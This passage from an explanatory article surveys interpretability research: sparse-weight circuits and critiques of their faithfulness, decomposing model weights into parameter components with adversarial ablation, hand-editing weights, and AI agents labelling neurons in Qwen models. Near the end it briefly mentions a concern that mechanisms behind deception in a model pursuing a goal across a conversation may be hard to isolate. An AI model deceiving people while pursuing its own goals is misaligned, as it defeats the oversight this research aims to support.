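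A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and another uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. OpenAI calls its explanations of behaviours like this partial but good enough to predict what the model does.

### What the zeros cost

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues could make the circuits smaller and the predictions better by widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights. A wider model has more possible connections, so training can find better ones, and each neuron has fewer nonzero connections.

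This method has been hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The models compared in the study had between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights. Reading the largest one at one nonzero weight per second would take about 171 days without breaks, and that model is tiny compared with current language models.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that AI chips move and multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units for multiplying dense matrices are about 16 times faster than everything else on the chip. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could not match one designed for dense models, because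 it would need extra space for the wiring that sends each weight to the right place.

They therefore do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. Gao hopes to train a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and use it to learn what to look for in other models. This would require sparse and dense models to have similar mechanisms. Both kinds predict the same tokens poorly and miscount brackets, but this is only preliminary evidence.

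Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's at every layer. When they changed the "which mark" channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. As with the transcoders for Claude, though, people using this method are reading a substitute for the original model.

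Others have looked for ways to avoid training a sparse model from scratch. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models with up to 7 billion parameters until attention used only about 0.4% of its possible connections between tokens. The models still predicted text as well as before. Having fewer connections makes it easier to see which tokens influence which, but the method makes the attention pattern sparse, not the weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) proposes rewriting a dense model's weight matrices in terms of sparse ones.

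### Did pruning find what the model does?

A small circuit that does the task might still work differently from the full model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories and found good reason to worry that this happens.

The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third task, two did. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one task, the model reads a phrase like *when leo ran to the beach* and has to continue with *he* or *she*. Drori found a circuit of about 10 nodes that does this.

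Drori then replaced the right answers with nonsense, so that the next word should be *is* after a phrase with a male name and *when* after a phrase with a female name. Training on stories would not teach a model this rule. Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. This circuit is three times as large as the one for the real task, which is somewhat reassuring, but it is still small for something the model does not do.

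Pruning can create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have by removing one of two nodes that cancel each other. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score for *is* whenever the name is male, and another subtracts 5. In the full model, the name then has no effect on the score for *is*. If the pruning program deletes the second node, the first raises the score for *is* after every male name.

Drori found other signs that this sort of thing happens on real tasks:

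- In the full model, the attention head used for the pronoun task attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit the same head attends equally to every token, and gets away with it because the only values left are close to zero everywhere except on names.
- One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, after pruning.
- Another node told questions from statements after pruning, but its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them in the full model.

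In a third kind of test, Drori used sentences such as *when leo went to the shop, mia urged him*, where the pronoun refers to the first name. The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model could not have been relying on the second rule, because it still gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Of these runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that followed the second rule and failed almost every time on names of the same gender.

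Some of the problem may come from a step that rescales the activations to a standard size just before the model computes its output. Pruning shrinks the activations, so this step magnifies what is left, and a few nodes can have the influence that many had before. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger, and their answers for same-gender names improved in one model but got worse in a smaller one.

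Drori set deleted nodes to zero, while OpenAI set them to their average values, and this difference probably matters. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 nodes. A commenter on the post was surprised that zero gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

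Drori concludes, fairly, that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The experiments show that a circuit can be small, accurate and easy to explain without describing the model it came from. They don't show that the circuit for quotation marks is wrong, and the bracket circuit passed a test on the full model that Drori's circuits would probably have failed. Deleting a circuit from the full model doesn't establish whether it describes that model either. In the example with the two nodes, deleting the one that adds 5 would upset the balance and change the model's answers, so that node would look important.

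Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in their paper. Their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, a supposedly irrelevant node must be able to take the value it had on any other input, not just its average, without affecting the result. Any two activations with the same supposed meaning must also be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues argued that using averages was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, but Drori's nonsense task makes that hard to maintain.

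Another reply to Drori proposes a test in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete, rather than deleting them all, and tries to make the loss as high as possible. In the example, the adversary would keep the node that subtracts 5, and the circuit for *is* would stop working. A circuit that works under every such choice can't depend on a lucky set of deletions. Choosing the deletions at random would be a weaker version of the same test. The adversary needs limits, or it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter suggests making it use the same deletions for a whole batch of inputs. The commenter's group already uses adversarial ablation in training to split a model's weights into components.

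### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a group of weights does on one task. The same weights may do something else on other text, as the 32 unused connections in the quotation circuit suggest. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether one short description of a single weight can hold for everything the model reads.

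They sampled nonzero weights from four models: OpenAI's sparse model of Python, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on stories, and Pythia-70M, a dense model with 70 million parameters. For each weight, they did the following:

1. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on a large amount of text, and recorded the change in loss and the places where the predictions changed most.
2. They showed those places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function looks at a token and its neighbours and answers yes or no to whether the weight matters there.
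3. They put the weight back only where a function said yes, and measured how much of the change in loss this undid. This is the recovery score.
4. They put the weight back only where the function said no, and measured the same thing. This is the inverse score.

If *L* is the normal loss, *L*₀ the loss without the weight, and *L*ᵧ the loss with the weight restored where the function says yes, then

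recovery = 1 − (*L*ᵧ − *L*)/(*L*₀ − *L*).

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored in all the other places. A good description has a recovery score near 1 and an inverse score near 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim counted a weight as interpretable if its best description had a recovery score of at least 0.75, had an inverse score of at most 0.25, and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

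Removing one weight in the Python model changed the loss by 0.00042. According to the language model's description, this weight matters when the current token is `import` or `from`. Restoring the weight at those tokens undid the whole change, and restoring it everywhere else undid none of it.

The inverse score helps exclude vague descriptions. A function that returned true for 40% of tokens at random would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, so it would fail on both scores. The limit of one half also rules out functions that succeed by returning true for nearly every token.

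With 100 attempts per weight, some descriptions will fit by luck, so the researchers tested each one on text the language model had not seen. They repeated the test on ten separate samples and called a weight robustly interpretable only if its score passed the threshold and was reliably better than the score of a weight with no real description.

| Model | Passed one test on new text | Robustly interpretable |
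|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5% | 0.4% |

The percentages are of nonzero weights. The original abstract gives the figures in the middle column, and a later abstract gives 12% to 31% for the sparse models. That range matches neither column but is closer to the single-test rates, so it apparently reflects a less demanding standard than the robust rates. The difference matters most for the dense models, which lose nearly all of their apparently readable weights under the stricter standard. In Pythia, more than half of the variation in scores between weights came from which sample of text the researchers used, whereas in the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation reflected real differences between weights.

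The comparison between sparse and dense models is more reliable than any single percentage here. When the researchers used other language models to write the descriptions, the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. The gap between Drori's two models is especially useful because both were trained on the same stories.

What a short function can express also limits the rates. One weight in the Python model helps stop it from closing a string too early. When a function could use only the current token, the best description scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the function use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. Weights that depend on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would still count as unreadable, as would many weights whose effect is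 too small to measure reliably.

Reading individual weights can reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron for verbs of speech such as *said* and *whispered* has 86 incoming weights. Six of the strongest raise its activation on such verbs, and three lower it on verbs of thinking such as *believed*. Someone who only looked at when the neuron fires would identify it as a detector for speech verbs but miss how it distinguishes them from the verbs most easily confused with them.

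Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of weights in the sparse models have an explanation, but they are counting the weights that are zero. If only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a person who understood none of the nonzero weights could still say that 99.9% of the weights have an explanation. At least 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust description yet.

Even a description with a perfect score shows only when a weight matters, not what it does. The description of the `import` weight doesn't identify which next tokens the weight makes more likely or which other weights it works with. People know both for the quotation mark circuit. A reader with only the description would know where in a program to look for the weight's effect, but would have to trace the weight's connections to explain that effect.

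## Splitting a 67-million-weight language model into parameter components

Single weights in a dense model are hard to describe, partly because they rarely do anything on their own. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for a unit that is easier to describe. They split the matrices of an ordinary dense language model with 67 million weights into pieces that add up to the originals, aiming for each piece to do one small job.

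### One matrix, two pieces

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), and setting any of its four entries to zero would change that output. But the matrix is also the sum of two others:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| First piece | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Second piece | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

The second piece turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so removing it doesn't change the output for that input. The first piece likewise turns (1, −1) into (0, 0).

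The first piece is 1.5 times the outer product of (1, 1) with itself, and the second is 0.5 times the outer product of (1, −1) with itself. The outer product of two lists is the table of every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. Matrices of this form are called rank-one. A rank-one piece *UV*ᵀ turns an input *x* into (*V* · *x*)*U*, so it reads one number from the input, along the direction *V*, and writes that multiple of *U*. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a more scalable version of the method, describes a piece by what it reads, when it is active and what it writes.

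The best way to split a matrix depends on its inputs. If the matrix above received only (1, 0) or (0, 1), it would need both pieces every time. Splitting it by columns would then be better, with one piece that turns (1, 0) into (2, 1) and another that turns (0, 1) into (1, 2). Because the weights alone don't determine the pieces, the method also has to run the model on a lot of text.

### Four requirements

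The model has four layers and learned from the Pile, a large collection of text and code. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices in its attention and neuron layers, which contain about 28 million weights, and left out the tables that translate tokens into activations and back. They wrote each matrix as

*W* = *U*₁*V*₁ᵀ + *U*₂*V*₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder for whatever the pieces miss. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. The paper calls the pieces subcomponents, because several can form a larger component, but they were usually readable without any grouping.

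The pieces have to meet four requirements:

1. Together with the remainder, they add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs as few of them as possible for any one token.
3. Removing the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output the same.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The remainder guarantees the first requirement, and a penalty on its size stops it from absorbing everything. To meet the second requirement, another network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. Training penalises high importances.

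To enforce the third requirement, the training program multiplies each piece by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*,

where *r* can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. The program compares the altered model's predictions with the original's, then adjusts the pieces and the importance network to bring the two closer.

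A rank-one piece is fairly simple, but it can still do two unrelated jobs, for instance one when its reading is positive and another when it is negative. Training therefore includes a penalty that grows slightly faster than the share of tokens for which a piece is important. One piece that matters for half of all tokens adds more to the penalty than two pieces that each matter for a quarter, so splitting the jobs between two pieces lowers the penalty.

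### Why an adversary chooses the removals

If the program always removed all the unimportant pieces at once, the pieces could just be a list of answers. Each passage in the training data could have its own piece, which would make the model give the right output for that passage and be marked as unimportant everywhere else. One last piece could correct the total, so the pieces would add up to the weights and each passage would need only one. This cheat fails if some of the unimportant pieces stay on, because pieces made for other passages then interfere.

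*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method in this family. Each of its pieces was as large as the whole network, so it needed a lot of memory. Users also had to guess how many pieces each input would need, and the method estimated importance from gradients, which is often inaccurate. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems with rank-one pieces, an importance network and random removals, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

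Random removal turned out to be too lenient a test for language models. Suppose 100 pieces have an importance of 0, and half of them raise the score of some word by 0.1 each while the other half lower it by 0.1 each. When the pieces are set to random strengths, their effects nearly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.3. Keeping the 50 that raise the score and removing the rest would raise it by 5.

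The 2026 method adds an adversary that, at each training step, adjusts the strengths of the unimportant pieces to make the predictions as bad as possible. If two pieces cancel each other, both count as important, even though removing them together has no effect. Drori pruned without this safeguard and got a small circuit for a nonsense rule that the full model did not follow.

When Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished pieces, they limited the adversary in the way the reply to Drori proposes, by making it use the same strengths for a whole batch of text. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

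### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

The researchers allowed for 38,912 components, but only 9,972 were in use after training. Processing a token required an average of 205 of them, about 2%. At one label per second, a person could read all the labels in under three hours, and those for an average token in about three and a half minutes. Reading the 28 million weights at the same rate would take almost 11 months.

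Each piece consists of 1,536 to 3,840 numbers, so together the pieces contain between 15 million and 38 million, which doesn't make the list of numbers much shorter, if at all. The pieces are easier to read because one label covers thousands of numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, wrote each label after seeing up to 30 passages in which the piece mattered.

To see how much the pieces captured, the researchers ran the model without the remainder and with different pieces switched on.

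| What was left on | Loss |
|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

A loss of 2.71 is equivalent to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.94 to choosing among 19. This gap is larger than it looks, since the original model reached 2.94 after only 12% of its training. The model also did better with the unimportant pieces at random strengths than without them, so they must contribute something.

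The adversary caused much more damage. The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the predictions moved from the original model's. It is 0 for identical predictions and would be at most 10.8 here for a model that considered every token equally likely. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 rounds of adjustment by the adversary, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. So an adversary given enough rounds can make the model far worse than guessing by changing only pieces that are supposed to be unimportant. The third requirement holds reasonably well for random removals and weak adversaries, but the researchers acknowledge that the pieces are less robust than they would like.

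### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parameter components with transcoders, which imitate a model's blocks of neurons. They tested whether the items each method found had a coherent meaning by showing a language model several passages that activated an item and one that did not, and asking it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The components did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than transcoders that were trained, as the components were, to preserve the model's final output.

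That result depends on ignoring cases where a piece's importance was 0.1 or less. The pieces scored much lower when those cases were included, which means that weak activations of a piece often don't fit its label. The cutoff still seems fair, because dropping these cases raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

The researchers also replaced all four blocks of neurons at once. For a given number of active items, the parameter components raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders did. Transcoders trained on the final output matched or beat the components, but only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained only on the original model's activations, and the best of these raised the loss by 0.18 when tested the same way. When this group received activations containing errors from the transcoders in earlier layers, they raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with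 such errors did badly without them, which suggests they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. The parameter components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under both conditions.

Larger dictionaries also tend to divide the same subject more finely, as happened with San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet. The number of active transcoder entries grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. But the number of parameter components in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number allowed ranged from half to four times the original. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce ever narrower components just because more are allowed.

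### Attention spread over several heads

Each layer of the model has six attention heads. Researchers usually study heads one at a time, but several heads can perform one function together. Most components of the query and key matrices span all six heads in their layer.

Leaving out an adjustment for distance, the score that decides how much a head attends from the current token *x* to an earlier token *y* is a sum over pairs of pieces:

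score = Σ (*V*_q · *x*)(*U*_q · *U*_k)(*V*_k · *y*),

where q stands for a query piece and k for a key piece. The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds to the current token, and the last is how strongly the key piece responds to the earlier one. The middle factor depends only on the weights, so a person can calculate it for each head before running the model on any text. In the second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use, which makes 720 pairs.

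One pair stood out because both its pieces matter for nearly every token and their weights fit together best at short distances, in several heads. Before any test, this suggested that the pair makes those heads attend to the tokens just before the current one. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

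The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, and different heads cover different distances.

A third example shows how a label can miss part of what a piece does. One query piece responds to verbs such as *is* and *seems* almost everywhere they appear, but it usually affects the output only if *it*, *there* or *here* came earlier. The query piece therefore matters in *it is* but usually not in *she is*. It works with two key pieces, one for *it* and one that responds mainly to *there*. Together, they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence.

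### The princess and the bracket

Given *The princess lost*, the model predicts *her* with a probability of 59%. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components needed for this prediction, again while an adversary interfered with the rest, and found 150. They then drew an attribution graph showing how strongly these components influence one another.

Two routes contribute most. One detects *princess* in the first layer, and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the word *lost*. Removing the last piece of this route from the full model changed the model's top prediction to *his*. The other detects the verb *lost* and makes pronouns more likely.

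Without the adversary, the search kept only six pieces, which follow the same two routes. On their own, these six give *her* a probability of 90%, higher than the full model does. But when an adversary controlled the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six can produce the answer, but they leave out most of what keeps the model from predicting something else. Under the same test, the probability with the 150 pieces fell only to 44%, so even the larger circuit is incomplete.

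The circuit for the prince sentence had 160 pieces, 95 of which were also among the 150 in the princess circuit. The small version of each circuit had six pieces. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six pieces for the prince, the model predicted *his*. They suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them.

For the text `< u , v`, the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 55%, using a circuit of 158 pieces. Attention in the second layer copies information about the opening bracket to the later token. This helps trigger a query in the third layer that searches for an opening bracket, so the two layers partly work in sequence. Removing the third layer's attention output cut the probability of `>` to 2% and raised that of `)` from 8% to 28%, which means the model could still predict a closing bracket but could no longer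 match its type to the opening one.

The circuit for closing quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model had only 12 nodes. Its size isn't directly comparable to that of the bracket circuit, because OpenAI's pruning had no adversary and its task was to choose between two marks. But the stricter test may explain some of the difference, since the search without an adversary found only 14 pieces for the bracket too. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of earlier work on circuits. They traced only a small part of their own large circuits by hand, and they could not make sense of one piece in the bracket circuit.

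### Rewriting a piece by hand

If the labels are right, people should be able to change the model's behavior by editing its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They changed the output of one so that the model would write the letter *o* after the colon, making a surprised face.

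They left the piece's read direction *V* alone and replaced its write direction *U*. If *û* is the direction in the model's output table that stands for *o*, the new matrix is

*W* − *UV*ᵀ − α*ûV*ᵀ,

where α sets the strength of the edit. The second term removes the old piece and the third adds the new one. The third term has a minus sign because this piece's reading is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the piece now adds 6 in the direction of *o*.

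The edit worked as intended, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says it was the first approach the researchers tried. They could predict its main effect from the label and the formula, but had to measure its side effects. For comparison, they used a standard method called LoRA to train small additions to the same matrix to produce the same behaviour. An addition trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but other text more. An addition trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

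The researchers also admit they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit is therefore good evidence about this piece's label but much weaker evidence about the labels of thousands of others. It goes further than steering Claude with an autoencoder's feature, because it permanently changes the model's weights.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, written at Goodfire, describes a later, stricter test of a label on the same model. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German by changing one number, the strength of the one component whose label mentioned only German. Flipping the component's sign reduced German predictions to the level of guessing and barely affected English. Finding the right strength took about four tokens of German text, compared with 32 for LoRA, although the method had already processed plenty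 of German when it split the model.

The edit left French and Spanish almost unharmed, even though the training included nothing to protect them, whereas LoRA often ruined both. The edit did harm Italian, and a closer look at the passages that activate the component confirmed that it was not purely German. Its German label had predicted most of the edit's effects, but not the harm to Italian. A commenter asked whether a sparse autoencoder would have done as well, but nobody had tested this.

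### Splitting only the part that matters

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a search for only the pieces that the model uses on chosen text. Everything else stays in the remainder, which the adversary can remove when the model processes the chosen text but not when it processes other text. Finding the pieces used for CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, took about 7% of the computation used for the full split. The search found 1,638 pieces, which reproduced the model's predictions for CSS fairly well when run alone but failed on other languages.

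Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token tables. Python programmers usually write `import numpy as np` and `import pandas as pd`. The researchers chose two pairs of pieces that seemed to store these abbreviations and swapped what the pieces in each pair write, rescaling them to match. As predicted, the model then completed `import numpy as` with `pd` and `import pandas as` with `np`. Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where it predicted `np` or `pd` for some other reason.

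The swap is a stronger test than removing a piece, because the training did not reward pieces that people could rewire. The researchers tried it only on those two pairs, so they did not need many attempts to succeed. But short memorised phrases are probably among the easiest things to edit.

The method can also miss backup mechanisms. If a model has two ways to do the same job and either is enough, the penalty on importance favors keeping only one in the decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with such duplicates, and the method missed many of them. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS pieces. Someone who tried to erase a fact by removing every piece on such a list could leave a second copy behind.

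### Larger models and unexplained interactions

The forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious, although Sharkey worked on both papers. They say that applying it to the leading language models would mean scaling it up by several orders of magnitude, without known answers to guide the work. The importance network accounts for a large part of the computation. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as it helps to explain. Nobody has to read those weights, but people do have to rely on the network's estimates of which pieces matter, except where they check them by removing pieces.

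Even a complete set of labelled pieces would not explain how the pieces work together. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a ReLU neuron's total and another subtracts 2. The total is −1, so the neuron outputs 0 and the first piece has no effect. Without the second piece, the neuron would output 1. An attribution graph reduces such an interaction to one number for one input, and nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they might have been, but consider it far from definitive.

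A reader of the announcement worried that the method relies on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while the mechanisms people most want to find, such as those behind deception, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that the method had found the pair that attends to recent tokens, which is active almost all the time, but would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. This limitation matters because a model could pursue a goal throughout a conversation.

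### Is there one right set of pieces?

If a network has one true set of mechanisms, repeating the method from a different random start should find the same components. Bushnaq and colleagues split the model several times and matched each component with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained components score 0.13. Transcoders trained in the usual way matched much more closely across runs, at 0.61 to 0.81, though those trained on the final output matched slightly less closely than the components did.

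Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) leaves every input unchanged. We can split it into the outer products of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with themselves, or into half the outer products of (1, 1) and (1, −1) with themselves. If the inputs point in all directions, neither split is better, and only the sum of the two pieces is meaningful. Vigouroux and Sharkey list this as one of several reasons runs can differ. Query and key pieces can also rotate together without changing the attention scores, as the word vectors and weights did in the toy language model. Runs can also differ because training stopped too early or went wrong, and the similarity scores don't distinguish between these causes.

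If the disagreement between runs is mostly of the harmless kind, grouping the pieces into larger components should increase the similarity. It rose only from 0.28 for whole pieces to 0.32 for groups, but the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully. They doubt that agreement between runs is the right goal, and care more about whether the pieces reflect what the model does. They think a network may well have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case two people could label different pieces of the same weights and both be right.

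## Reading the neurons of Qwen and other large models with AI agents

Unlike parameter components, which a method has to find, neurons are already defined by a model's architecture. Many researchers had given up on them because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons, far too many for people to study at the pace they managed with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Several groups now leave much of this work to AI agents, which can run experiments on a neuron and report the results.

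Early attempts to interpret the neurons of language models had little success. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 the median neuron in a one-layer model at Anthropic scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. That year he also started a project at OpenAI in which one language model described the neurons of another. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

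In his October 2026 essay, he gives a very different figure for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of what he calls neuron poles had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

### Why a neuron has two poles

A ReLU neuron passes on zero or a positive number. Qwen and most other recent language models use a gated neuron, which computes two weighted totals from its inputs, a gate *g* and a second total *u*. It passes on

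SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + e^(−*g*)).

| Gate *g* | Second total *u* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.9 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

When the gate is positive, *u* passes through and keeps its sign, but when the gate is strongly negative, almost none of it does. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of output weights by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one adds. Cammarata counts the two signs separately because they can occur on different kinds of text.

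### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose it reaches 10 on text about the *Titanic*, 3 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. It has one job if only activations above 5 count, but three if the cutoff is 1.

Cutoffs based on rank give different results again. If 500 tokens in a million are about the *Titanic*, at least 29,500 of the 30,000 tokens in the top 3% of activations are about something else. A cutoff at half the maximum would keep only the 500. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to every neuron and would rather go by how often each neuron naturally fires.

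The tool can also be at fault. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", but the tool used only earlier text. Correcting this is fair, but such corrections tend to raise the figure, because a researcher who checks each exception closely will explain some of them away and is less likely to check the neurons that already seem clean as closely.

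Cammarata estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. That figure would include a neuron with three related jobs, even though it has no single main job. He says the samples were small, and that he included an overall number mainly because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% can't measure how much cleaner networks have become, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed at once. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds several definitions in use for a unit with a single meaning. The unit might have to fire on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, have a short description, play a single causal role, or be impossible to split further. The same unit can meet one of these definitions and fail another.

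### Judging a neuron by what it writes

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, shows how far two of these definitions can diverge. It is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

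Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this example to argue that earlier researchers were wrong to focus on what activates a neuron. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, instead interpreted what neurons add to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

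That 1% is a share of sampled cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons contribute only one concept. A neuron could contribute one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, but never both at once. We also learn little from the result about what triggers a neuron. Someone who knew only that this neuron writes "John" would not expect it to activate in a text about passwords.

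Still, this is closer to reading weights than most work on large models. A neuron's output weights are fixed after training, so once someone has translated them into a concept, the translation should hold on new text. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a reader doesn't need a new dictionary for each layer.

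They found that each fact was spread over many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them before the model got the fact wrong. In the small network from 1986, this kind of spreading meant that a reader couldn't find a particular word in any one place. In these larger models, the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader has to look at many neurons but can make sense of most of them.

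### How Goodfire's agents describe a neuron

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its neurons sit in separate groups called experts, and a component called a router selects a few experts for each token.

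They set out three ways neurons could have been unreadable. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of neurons or directions meant anything. A neuron might respond strongly to inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

Their procedure has four steps:

1. Trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output.
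2. Group the cases that work through similar circuits. Each group is a mode.
3. Have AI agents experiment on the neuron and write a description in ordinary language.
4. Give the description to another language model, the judge, and test what it can do with it.

Grouping by circuit is meant to avoid arguments about whether two passages are about the same thing. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

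### What the judge could predict

Given a neuron's description, the judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. For a Colorado neuron, the judge only has to tell a passage that activates it from, say, a recipe or a football report. Passages about Utah would be a harder test of whether the label should be "Colorado" or "western states".

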